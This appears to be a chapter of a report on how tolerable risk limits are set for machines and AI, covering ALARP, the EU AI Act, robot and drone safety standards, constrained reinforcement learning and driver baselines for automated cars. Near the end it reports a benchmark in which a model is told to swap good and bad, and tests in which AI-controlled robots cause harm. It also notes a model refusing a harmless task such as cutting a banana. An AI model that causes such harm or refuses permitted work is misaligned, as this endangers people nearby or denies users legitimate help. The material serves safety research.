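Less obvious assumptions can matter just as much. If the robot lasts 20 years and the benefit is spread evenly over them, the company has to convert future benefits to present value. HSE discounts safety benefits at an effective 1.5% a year, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. The benefit is then about £38,900 and the ratio 2.6. At the 3.5% that HSE applies to costs, the benefit would be £32,200 and the ratio 3.1, so the company could reject the guard even at a factor of 3. Counting injuries would lower the ratio. HSE values an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more at £45,600. If the guard also prevented one such injury over the robot's life, the undiscounted ratio would fall to 1.1 and the guard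 would be compulsory at a factor of 2.

Neither regulator accepts a cost-benefit analysis alone as an ALARP case, which is sensible because there are so many ways to change its result.

### Good practice, "as far as possible" and the EU AI Act

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. HSE and ONR compare the duty holder's safeguards with "relevant good practice", meaning measures that the regulator has recognised as sufficient in similar circumstances. A duty holder may use other measures if they are at least as effective. Good practice is a lower standard than best practice, so if a few companies adopt a higher standard, HSE does not enforce it on the rest until HSE has evaluated and recognised that standard. A new technology may have no relevant good practice, in which case the duty holder has to follow whatever existing practice partly applies and justify its other safeguards from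 first principles.

European medical device law sounds stricter, because it requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, report that the European Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard that treated this phrase as equivalent to ALARP. A revised version ruled out economic considerations. The body representing the organisations that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk, and one published piece of advice was to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. The current regulation allows manufacturers to stop where a further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk, so they need not, for example, turn an electrosurgical instrument down until it no longer works. Under this rule, the £100,000 guard would be compulsory whatever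 the ratio, unless it made the machine less useful.

The Commission copied "as far as possible" into its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but without the sentence about benefit and risk. The proposal applied the phrase to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or public services, and also required that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this unworkable. A developer can always add one more safeguard, and the proposal's only guide to when to stop was the "state of the art". They find that term close to circular, because it is unclear whether technical standards follow the state of the art or define it. In practice, they argue, the proposal would leave value judgements about fundamental rights to standards bodies, which consist mainly of industry insiders, or to the usual practice of large companies. They cite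 Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino instead propose reasonableness, as courts apply it in negligence cases. A judge considers how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost and how far they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that engineers are badly placed to make such judgements before a product is in use, and that companies have an incentive to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. They would therefore weight the comparison towards safety, have regulators issue guidance and give affected people a say. They suggest ALARP as a compromise because it is already weighted towards safety.

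Their case against an unqualified "as far as possible" is strong, because experience with medical devices shows that companies weigh costs anyway and hide it. Their claim that a reasonableness standard makes these judgements transparent holds only if someone outside the company can read them. If only the company and its inspector see the ALARP file, the people at risk still can't see the reasoning.

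The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 took parts of each draft. Article 9 requires providers to use design and development to eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified "as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's draft. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", where the Parliament had written "reasonably judged". The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, a restriction taken from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. It calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures but leaves out the Parliament's proposals to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits and to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant.

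The final text is more flexible than the proposal, but it contains no explicit cost test and sets no level of acceptable risk. A provider that wanted to omit a £100,000 safeguard could argue that the safeguard was not "appropriate", and a regulator could answer that it was technically feasible. Under ALARP, they could at least argue about the ratio of the safeguard's cost to the reduction in risk.

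### Complaints from economists and industry

Spending £100,000 on a guard with a benefit of £45,280 looks like waste to an economist. The guard costs £5 million per death prevented, and a road scheme that only just passed at the official value of preventing a death would prevent about twice as many deaths for the same money. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* is mainly about this conflict between gross disproportion and conventional cost-benefit analysis.

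One defence is that the company would not otherwise spend the money on roads. Similarly, HSE says that when it decides whether a railway operator should invest in safety, it cannot consider whether the National Health Service would make better use of the money, because that is a matter for the government. A second defence is that the disproportion factor compensates for uncertain estimates, many of which come from the party that would have to pay. This justifies some weighting, but the correction is crude, because a factor of 3 does not make up for a company's risk estimate that is ten times too low.

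Industry complains less about the principle than about proving compliance. In the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), nuclear companies report that it is hard to tell when "enough evidence is enough", and that this uncertainty leads to overcautious decisions, delays and sometimes an increase in another kind of risk. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* describes ALARP as coming to mean as low as the regulator will permit. It also reports that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and that some operators are told only a court can settle the point.

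The government's reply is a set of principles that the nuclear industry and its regulators wrote together. They encourage making rough estimates instead of long analyses, reusing earlier decisions where circumstances match, and providing a way to get a second opinion. These principles should help most with familiar equipment. With a new kind of system, there are few earlier decisions to reuse, and a rough estimate may be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

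### ALARP for AI systems

For AI, the main attraction of ALARP is that developers must keep improving a system even after it has passed every other test. For example, a chatbot that gives unsafe answers to 0.05% of the AILuminate benchmark's prompts meets the absolute limit of 0.1% for the top grade. Under ALARP, its developer would still have to add another filter unless the filter's cost were grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevented.

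ALARP also becomes more demanding as software is used on more machines. A mechanical guard costs £100,000 for every robot, so the ratio of 2.2 stays the same for a fleet of any size. If the safeguard is instead a software change, it might cost £100,000 to develop and almost nothing to copy. On 100 robots it would prevent two expected deaths, a benefit worth about £4.5 million, and no plausible factor would excuse leaving it out. HSE also accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, but this allowance is weaker for AI because a developer can often update a deployed model without rebuilding anything.

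The second step of the procedure, estimating how much each safeguard helps, is difficult because AI safeguards overlap and their benefits do not simply add up. Suppose two filters each block 800 of 1,000 harmful requests. Adding the second filter blocks another 160 if the two filters' misses are unrelated, but none if both miss the same 200. A developer therefore has to test safeguards in combination, and against attackers who adapt, before it can claim that one more filter is not worth its cost.

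The estimates are weaker still for catastrophes. A hypothetical disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of about £2.3 trillion at HSE's value. A safeguard that lowered its probability by one in a million would be worth £2.3 million, and at a factor of 10 a developer would have to spend up to £23 million on it. If the safeguard lowered the probability by only one in a billion, it would be worth £2,264 and the developer would have to spend no more than about £23,000. Nobody can measure probabilities that small for an event that has never happened, so the required spending would depend on what the developer assumed.

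HSE handles such uncertainty by assuming a credible bad scenario. If a chemical might cause cancer, for example, an assessor can assume that it does and require strict controls. A regulator could similarly assume that a model can help someone build a weapon until the developer produces good evidence that it can't. This would stop developers from benefiting from ignorance, but it would also require some safeguards against dangers that turn out not to exist.

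The lack of an upper limit on risk is easier to fix. Suppose that a machine will cause an expected 0.5 deaths over 20 years among the five people who work beside it, and that the only safeguard that would prevent them costs £20 million. Preventing those deaths is valued at £1.13 million, so the safeguard costs almost 18 times its benefit and the operator meets its ALARP duty without installing it. Yet each worker faces a 1 in 200 chance of death every year, five times the British limit, which puts the machine in the unacceptable region. A developer that adopted ALARP for AI without an upper limit could justify a similarly high risk, and its case for releasing a dangerous model unchanged would grow stronger as the cost of making the model safe rose.

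Published attempts to apply ALARP to AI began with autonomous machines. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers outlines for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", which in British defence policy typically includes showing that its risk is tolerable and ALARP. The template supports that claim with an argument that the safety requirements cover all the necessary behaviour and that the system meets them. Meeting the requirements does not by itself show that no further safeguard was worth having, so the developer would still need to justify rejecting other safeguards.

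*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models, including deep neural networks, in safety-critical engineering. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs and takes the model's later benefits into account, so that an engineer can compare a new model quantitatively with an established method. This suits a narrow tool whose outputs feed into a known decision, because the consequences of an error can be traced. Under the paper's definition of ALARP, risk reduction stops when it becomes "disproportionate", rather than "grossly disproportionate". Read literally, this removes the weighting towards safety, so an engineer could reject the £100,000 guard once its cost clearly exceeded its benefit.

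*Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that frontier model developers already present safeguards implicitly in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, for instance as evidence that a model will not help with chemical or biological weapons. This evidence covers the safeguards a developer chose, but an ALARP case would also have to list those it rejected, with the cost and estimated benefit of each. A general statement that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, such as the one in Anthropic's safety policy, would not meet this requirement, because a model can be worth releasing and still lack a cheap safeguard.

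## Limits for robots and learned controllers

An industrial robot arm that fails to stop can crush the person beside it, so standards limit how often the systems that slow or stop the arm may fail. These are fixed limits, like aviation's one in a billion per flight hour, but they start from a judgement about severity instead of an accident record. Controllers that learn their behaviour from data also need a limit, which the person running the training often chooses as one of many training settings.

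### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a function of a machine's control system whose failure would put people at greater risk, such as an emergency stop. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, required only a few of them in 2011. The 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Each has a performance level (PL) from a to e, which a companion standard, ISO 13849-1, defines by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour:

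| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 years |

A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. It can injure someone only if a person is in the way at that moment. Suppose 10,000 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year, or 40 million hours in total. A stop function at the upper end of PL d would fail dangerously about 40 times a year across the fleet, and most of those failures would probably hurt no one.

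A designer traditionally chooses the level by answering three questions from ISO 13849-1: whether the injury would be serious or slight, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or rarely, and whether they could avoid it. A serious injury with frequent exposure leads to PL d if people can usually avoid it and PL e if they can't. A slight, rare and avoidable injury leads to PL a. The numerical limit therefore rests on the designer's ratings, none of which is an accident rate, and on how the ISO committee matched ratings to levels.

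The 2011 edition mostly skipped these questions. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains that it required PL d and "category 3", a design in which a single fault does not disable the function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committee, reports that the 2025 edition largely abandons this blanket rule and gives each function its own default. The emergency stop needs PL c. The protective stop, which a light curtain or scanner triggers, needs PL d, as does the function that holds a robot to its reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment.

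Very weak robots, called Class I, usually need only PL b, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d. To stop manufacturers from simply declaring a robot weak, ISO (2025) includes a test of the maximum force the arm can exert. Since September 2026, EU law has presumed that a manufacturer who follows the new standards meets the safety requirements they cover.

A performance level describes how reliably the control system does what its designers intended. Engineers calculate it from component failure rates, the circuit's structure and the share of faults that the system detects. The calculation does not cover errors such as a camera's learned image classifier failing to recognise a crouching person, because every component may be working as built when that happens.

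### Contact limits from pain thresholds

Some robots work beside people without a fence and limit their own force so that a collision does not injure anyone. This requires a numerical limit on how hard a robot may press or hit a person. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set a limit for each part of the body in 2016, and ISO 10218 has since absorbed most of its content.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. The experiment aimed to measure the onset of pain at 29 places on the body, according to *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a project summary from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. A device pressed on each place with increasing force, and 100 volunteers pushed a button when it began to hurt. The standards committee then selected values from the resulting distribution, as DGUV's *Human mechanical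 strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes. ISO/TS 15066 uses the 75th percentile, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had already reported pain at or below the limit. The limit is therefore mildly painful for most people but some way below injury.

Many of the other limits had weaker support. DGUV (2019) states that most of the biomechanical limits in the specification were provisional, because no complete set of verified values existed when the committee published it. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that has run its own volunteer studies, marks which values come from volunteers and which from the literature.

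The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* distinguishes clamping, where the person cannot move away, from a bump, where they can. ISO/TS 15066 allows a force of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, when a robot clamps a hand or presses on a chest, and 280 newtons for a bump. It does not permit any bump to the head.

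An engineer turns the force limit into a speed limit with a simple model of the collision:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body part).

Here F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part and m the moving masses. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the specification's figures give a maximum speed of about 1.4 metres per second for contact with a hand and 0.6 for contact with a chest. The chest's limit is lower because the chest, though softer, is too heavy to be pushed aside easily. If the robot can reach both, its designer has to use the lower speed.

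The contact limit sets how hard a robot may hit a worker, and the performance level sets how often a control system failure may leave that limit unenforced. Neither restricts the number of gentler contacts, so a robot that bumped a worker 50 times a day could comply with both.

The force limits also do not cover everything the robot might hold. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked a conference whether an application is acceptable if a weak, force-limited robot is handling a knife. For this reason, ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the 2025 edition and now treats collaboration as a property of the application, including the tool and the task. The edition also assumes a workplace open only to working adults, so its limits do not carry over to a toddler or a frail 85-year-old at home.

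### Drones and deaths on the ground

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommends the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need full aircraft certification. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA chose this value so that drones pose no greater risk to uninvolved people than crewed aircraft do, a baseline it regards as socially accepted. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly see and avoid each other, and one per billion where air traffic control separates them.

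An operator cannot measure deaths per million hours before flying, so SORA works back to something it can influence, the rate at which it loses control of the drone:

permitted losses of control per hour = 1 in a million ÷ expected deaths per loss of control.

If one loss of control in 100 would kill someone, the drone is allowed to go out of control at most once in 10,000 hours. In practice, the operator looks up a ground risk class. The table in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* puts a drone up to 1 metre across and no faster than 25 metres per second in class 5 over an area with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in population density adds a class. Measures such as flying where people are mostly indoors subtract one or two. The final class, combined with the risk of meeting other aircraft, determines how much evidence the operator must produce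 on design, maintenance and training. SORA does not apply above class 7.

This derivation is unusually easy to follow, but people still dispute the result. Twelve commenters sent EASA 106 comments in 2024 on proposed rules for high-risk drones. Several said the probabilities, including a limit of one in 100 million for catastrophic failures in the most demanding category, were arbitrary and overly conservative compared with crewed aviation. EASA replied that the numbers follow from SORA's targets, which answers the charge of arbitrariness only for someone who accepts those targets.

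The target's weakness is that it measures risk per flight hour. An airliner moves perhaps 150 people in an hour of flight, while a drone may deliver three parcels, so equal risk per hour is far from equal risk per unit of benefit. Like any rate, the target also doesn't limit total deaths. Drones flying 50 million hours a year could meet it and still kill almost 50 people annually.

### Humanoid robots

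An emergency stop cannot simply cut the motors of a humanoid robot, because without power the robot falls over, possibly onto someone. A robot arm bolted to the floor, by contrast, is usually safest with the power off. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. By June 2026 it had reached the stage where the committee reviews a draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a start date of July 2025 and a duration of three years, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

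The draft leaves out homes and other non-industrial settings, which fall under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. In June 2026, the second edition of that standard was a final draft awaiting approval. ISO (2026) has published ISO 18646-5, which covers the locomotion performance of legged robots and how to test it, but sets no tolerable rate of falls onto people.

China has more ambitious plans. A draft guideline from its industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The government wants to be able to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, two years before that deadline. On 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for electrical safety, mechanical safety and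 ethical design. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), also from Xinhua, reports that the ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to ask before intimate physical contact. Such rules define violations but don't set a tolerable rate for them.

Research has not filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety and that the use of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

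### Keeping expected violations below d

Many robots now learn to move by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation. If the reward counts only speed, the robot learns to be fast and careless. A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 textbook, adds a separate account for violations:

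maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

E is the expected value over many episodes of T steps, r is the reward at each step, and c is the cost, usually 1 if the robot violates a requirement at that step and 0 if it doesn't. Then d is the average number of violating steps per episode that the designer will tolerate. It is an absolute limit, which the earlier rule r ≤ c wrote as c.

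A common training method maximises reward minus a penalty λ for each violation. The software raises λ when violations exceed the limit d and lowers it when they fall below d.

Suppose a warehouse robot can work fast, with 10 deliveries and 0.5 violations per shift on average, or slowly, with 6 deliveries and 0.1 violations. The designer sets d = 0.2. Working fast all the time breaks the limit, and working slowly all the time wastes some of it. The best policy is to work fast in a random quarter of shifts:

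0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2 violations, and 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 deliveries.

For this solution, λ = (10 − 6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 10 deliveries per violation. A designer who chose 0.2 arbitrarily has in effect decided that preventing a violation is worth 10 deliveries. Anyone who finds that exchange rate absurd has a reason to change d, much as assessors applying ALARP ask whether a safeguard costs too much for what it prevents.

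The constraint is flawed because it holds only on average. In the example, a person who works beside the robot on a fast shift faces 0.5 expected violations, two and a half times the limit. The average can also hide rare disasters.

The guarantee fails in other ways too. It covers only violations that someone has coded into c. It applies only to the training environment, so a policy that meets d in simulation may exceed it on a real, slippery floor. The constraint normally applies only to the finished policy, so the robot may break it thousands of times while learning. Even the finished policy can exceed d, because a policy with millions of parameters can be optimized only approximately. When Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI compared methods in 2019, Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to respect such limits, exceeded them in nearly all the test environments, while the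 simpler method with an adjustable penalty did much better.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

A chance constraint limits how often anything goes wrong at all:

P(at least one violation during the episode) ≤ δ.

Two controllers can average the same number of violations per shift, yet one can pass and the other fail. Suppose controller A's violations occur independently across its shifts, while controller B has no violations in 99 shifts out of 100 and 20 in the remaining one.

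| | Expected violations per shift | Chance of at least one | Passes d = 0.2? | Passes δ = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0.2 | 18% | Yes | No |
| Controller B | 0.2 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

If a single violation is a catastrophe, B is much better, and only the chance constraint reflects this. But if 20 violations in one shift are much worse than 20 spread over 100 shifts, the chance constraint leads to the wrong choice, because it doesn't count violations after the first. A designer who cares about both concerns can impose both constraints. A conservative way to guarantee δ = 0.05 is to set d = 0.05, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations.

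The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the probability it sets. A controller that may violate a requirement with a probability of 0.001 at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent steps. To keep that chance below 5%, the designer can divide 5% by 1,000 and allow a probability of only 0.00005 per step.

Chance constraints also depend on what the designer assumes about errors. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from a person with an error whose standard deviation is 10 cm, and δ is 0.01 for a single pass. If the errors follow a bell curve, the robot needs a clearance of 23 cm. If the designer knows the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, the robot needs 99 cm to guarantee that the limit is met. Most robots could not do useful work at that distance, so designers tend to assume a bell curve. If large errors are more common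 than a bell curve predicts, as can happen when a camera faces the sun, the true probability of a violation can be many times δ.

### Doing no worse than the old policy

Sometimes nobody can say what d should be, but there is a controller in service that people already accept. Safe policy improvement makes it the baseline. A method may replace the old policy only if

P(J(new) ≥ J(old) − m) ≥ 1 − δ,

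where J is the average score of a policy and m the margin by which the new one may fall short. The δ here has a different meaning: it is the risk that unlucky data lead the method to approve a policy that is worse than the margin allows.

Suppose long service has shown that the old controller completes 80% of its deliveries on time and without touching anyone. The new one achieves 83% in 500 trial runs. With δ = 0.05, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the new controller's true score above 77.5%. It passes if m is 3 percentage points and fails if m is zero. At the same observed score, it would need about 1,700 runs to pass with no margin.

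Often the new policy has never run, and its developers have only records of the old one. They can estimate the new policy's score by giving more weight to recorded runs in which the old policy acted as the new one would. This method fails where the old policy never tried an action the new one prefers. To address this, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed in 2019 that the new policy copy the old one wherever the records contain too few examples of an action.

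The guarantee lapses if conditions have changed since the records were made, and it means little if the old controller was dangerous. If J counts only deliveries, a policy that delivers more and injures more people passes, so the developer has to run a second test on violations. Testing many candidates on the same data also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If 20 independent candidates are all slightly too bad to approve and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Careful methods choose a candidate on one part of the data and test it on another. If the comparison is repeated with each new version, every version may use up the margin again, so the permitted losses can add up.

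### How researchers choose d and δ

In the most widely used benchmarks, d is set by convention. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves towards goals among hazards. They used a limit of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in violation. The simulations contain no people, and the limit of 25 is not based on an amount of harm. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor from 2023, kept 25 as its default.

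In 2020, Zhang, Vuong and Ross limited simulated walking robots to half the speed that an unconstrained learner reached after a million training steps. This is a baseline rule with k = 0.5, but nobody had called the baseline robot safe, and a better unconstrained learner would have raised the limit. A 2023 benchmark for learning from recorded data tests each algorithm at three limits, which at least shows whether the algorithms' ranking depends on the limit. Researchers mostly set δ to 0.05 or 0.01, the usual levels in statistics.

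This is defensible for comparing algorithms, because a benchmark only tests whether an algorithm can stay below a stated limit, and 25 works as well as 10 for that. Using the same setting on a real machine is a problem, because a justified limit would be derived from the harm that violations cause. If a robot may injure someone at most once in 10,000 hours, and one violation in 50 causes an injury, it may commit one violation per 200 hours, so d for an eight-hour shift is 0.04.

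Work on driverless cars has started to make this connection. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) starts with limits on the rates of accidents, injuries and deaths and turns them into constraints on the car's decisions, such as how fast to approach a place where a pedestrian might step out. The constraints change with the conditions and the car's capabilities. In simulations where braking hard to avoid a jaywalker risked a collision with the car behind, setting separate limits for several levels of injury made the outcome safer.

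The definition of a violation can hide a second arbitrary choice. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. It counts an episode as unsafe if the robot crosses any applicable threshold, such as one on contact force. In one set of tasks, the open model OpenVLA-7B never broke some constraints but broke another in 12.5% of episodes. A looser force threshold would lower such a figure without any change in the robot, so the benchmark includes a separate analysis with other thresholds.

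### Robot constitutions and semantic safety

A cost function can count collisions, but no one can list in advance everything a household robot should not do. For example, it should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with an allergy. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call avoiding such harms semantic safety. Their remedy was a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that developers place in the prompt of the model controlling the robot. A model wrote most of the rules after generating pictures of everyday scenes with something dangerous added. It then looked for cases in which a rule would give a bad result and amended the rule.

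The ASIMOV benchmark tests the constitutions using such pictures, ethical dilemmas and American hospital reports of injuries. The model is given a situation and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction is undesirable or violates the constitution. The score is the share of answers that match human judgement.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal use | Model told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
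| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the bottom row. In normal use, the best constitution scored only about four points higher than no rules, and the model without rules was at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question. The large gain came when the model was under attack, because a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" leaves the model little room to apply a corrupted sense of right and wrong. The drawback of this constitution is its length of about 300,000 characters.

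The 12.3% error rate combines dangerous instructions that the model accepted with harmless ones that it refused. For example, it refused to cut a banana because the rules protected fragile items. Only the first kind of error counts toward the violation rate for a limit on harm. In another test, some constitutions caught all seven dangerous commands to a self-driving robot, but with so few commands, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence. Sermanet and colleagues present the constitutions as research and do not offer them for uses that need safety guarantees.

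Google DeepMind's robotics team soon upgraded the benchmark (*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of the new version that measures violations. A model receives a picture and a physical limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and has to point to the objects it may handle. The answer is a violation if any point falls on a forbidden object. On 164 such tasks, the leading models of September 2025 and their smaller versions had violation rates between 38.6% and 75%. Rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper caused the most errors. Models of the same generation did far better on written scenarios, where the three largest recognised the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average.

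The rates overstate how often a robot would go wrong in ordinary work, because the pictures are meant to be difficult and each contains a forbidden object. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 more examples, with a penalty for every forbidden point, its rate fell below those of all the major models. The penalty discourages violations, as a fixed λ would, but nobody chose a value of d at which the training should stop.

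Jindal and colleagues hope that such progress will let AI systems meet standards with performance levels, but the gap is still large. If a robot makes 100 decisions an hour that could injure someone, and the model alone has to reach PL d, it can get at most one decision in 100 million wrong. A flawless score on 164 tasks would show only that the error rate is below about 1.8%. A learned judgement can therefore add to a conventional stop function but cannot yet replace it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* likewise describes semantic reasoning layered on top of low-level systems for avoiding collisions.

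Newer models still cause harm when they control robots. *LEASH* (2026) tested six models as robot controllers on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, and the rate of harm ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Adding a separate safety layer, which checks the robot's plans and actions against one shared policy, reduced the rate.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google DeepMind's safest robotics model to date at following safety constraints and noticing people nearby, and says it can stop a robot when someone comes too close. The "safest to date" claim applies a baseline rule, with the company's earlier models as the baseline. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including work in any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction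 could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read strictly, this could rule out many of the homes and workplaces for which the company is developing the robots. A firm that wants to use a robot there has to find its own criterion for acceptable risk. *Risk acceptance*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, notes that some regulators have a clear test such as ALARP, while elsewhere the developer may need to justify the remaining risk case by case.

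## Choosing the human driver to compare with

Human drivers provide a baseline for driverless cars, because they already do the same job on the same roads. But their crash rates vary greatly, so "as safe as a human driver" can mean several things.

The easiest standard to calculate is the average of all drivers. An analyst divides total crashes by total miles driven, including those of people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. A sober and attentive driver is a stricter standard. To estimate that driver's crash rate, the analyst has to subtract both the crashes and the miles that involve impaired or distracted driving, but police record those crashes imperfectly and nobody records how many miles people drive while impaired or distracted.

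A competent and careful driver is also skilled, obeys the rules and looks ahead, so this standard is stricter still. No crash database identifies such drivers, so regulators usually describe their behaviour or borrow a standard from driving tests. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority equates a competent and careful driver with one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

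Engineers can also build a modelled driver, a set of equations that brakes or steers as a person would. They simulate a dangerous moment twice, once with the automated system and once with the model, and compare the outcomes. This test is strict in one respect, because a model with no lapses in attention reacts better than many people do. But the simulation starts only once the danger has arisen, so it doesn't account for conflicts that a careful driver might have avoided, for example by slowing down beside a parked van.

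Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards for automated vehicles: matching a competent and careful driver, matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver. The second is the strictest, since it allows only crashes that somebody else causes. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about everything beyond that.

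### What the legal texts require

| Text | Human comparator | Absolute requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission (2017) | Human driving overall | No choosing between victims by personal features | Advice, not law |
| UN Regulation 157 | Competent and careful driver | Certain collisions must not happen | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manually driven vehicle in a comparable service | Certain collisions must not happen | In force, amended in March 2026 |
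| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers, and road safety without automated vehicles | Acceptably low risk of traffic offences | Enacted, with safety principles still in draft |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Competent and careful driver | Obey traffic law, avoid collisions within the system's operating conditions | Adopted in June 2026 |

Under one of the German commission's 20 rules for the federal transport ministry, licensing an automated system is justified only if the system is expected to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks. In the notation of the baseline rule, k is 1 and b is the harm from human driving. The commission did not say which drivers, roads or years to use in measuring b. It also limited what a positive balance can justify. In an unavoidable accident, for example, the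 software may not choose between people by age or sex, even if doing so would save more years of life.

### UN Regulation 157 and its two model drivers

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane and can ask the driver to take over. *UN R157* (2022), an amendment from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, raised the regulation's original speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The system must avoid some collisions outright. In situations the regulation does not specify, the system must reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

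An annex contains two mathematical models of that driver, which help assessors decide whether a human could have prevented a given crash. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model responds when a slower car cuts in from the next lane.

In the simpler model, the driver starts to perceive a cut-in when the other car is more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its own lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and reaches a hard, constant deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.

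Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The modelled driver closes 11.5 metres of the gap before starting to brake and about 9.5 metres more while slowing to the other car's speed. If the gap was 25 metres when the other car began to drift over, the modelled driver avoids the crash, and the automated system should too. The modelled driver would crash if the gap was only 15 metres, so assessors can treat that collision as unpreventable.

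The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, rates danger on a sliding scale rather than reacting to a single trigger. It brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. It is meant to represent a defensive driver who slows down early.

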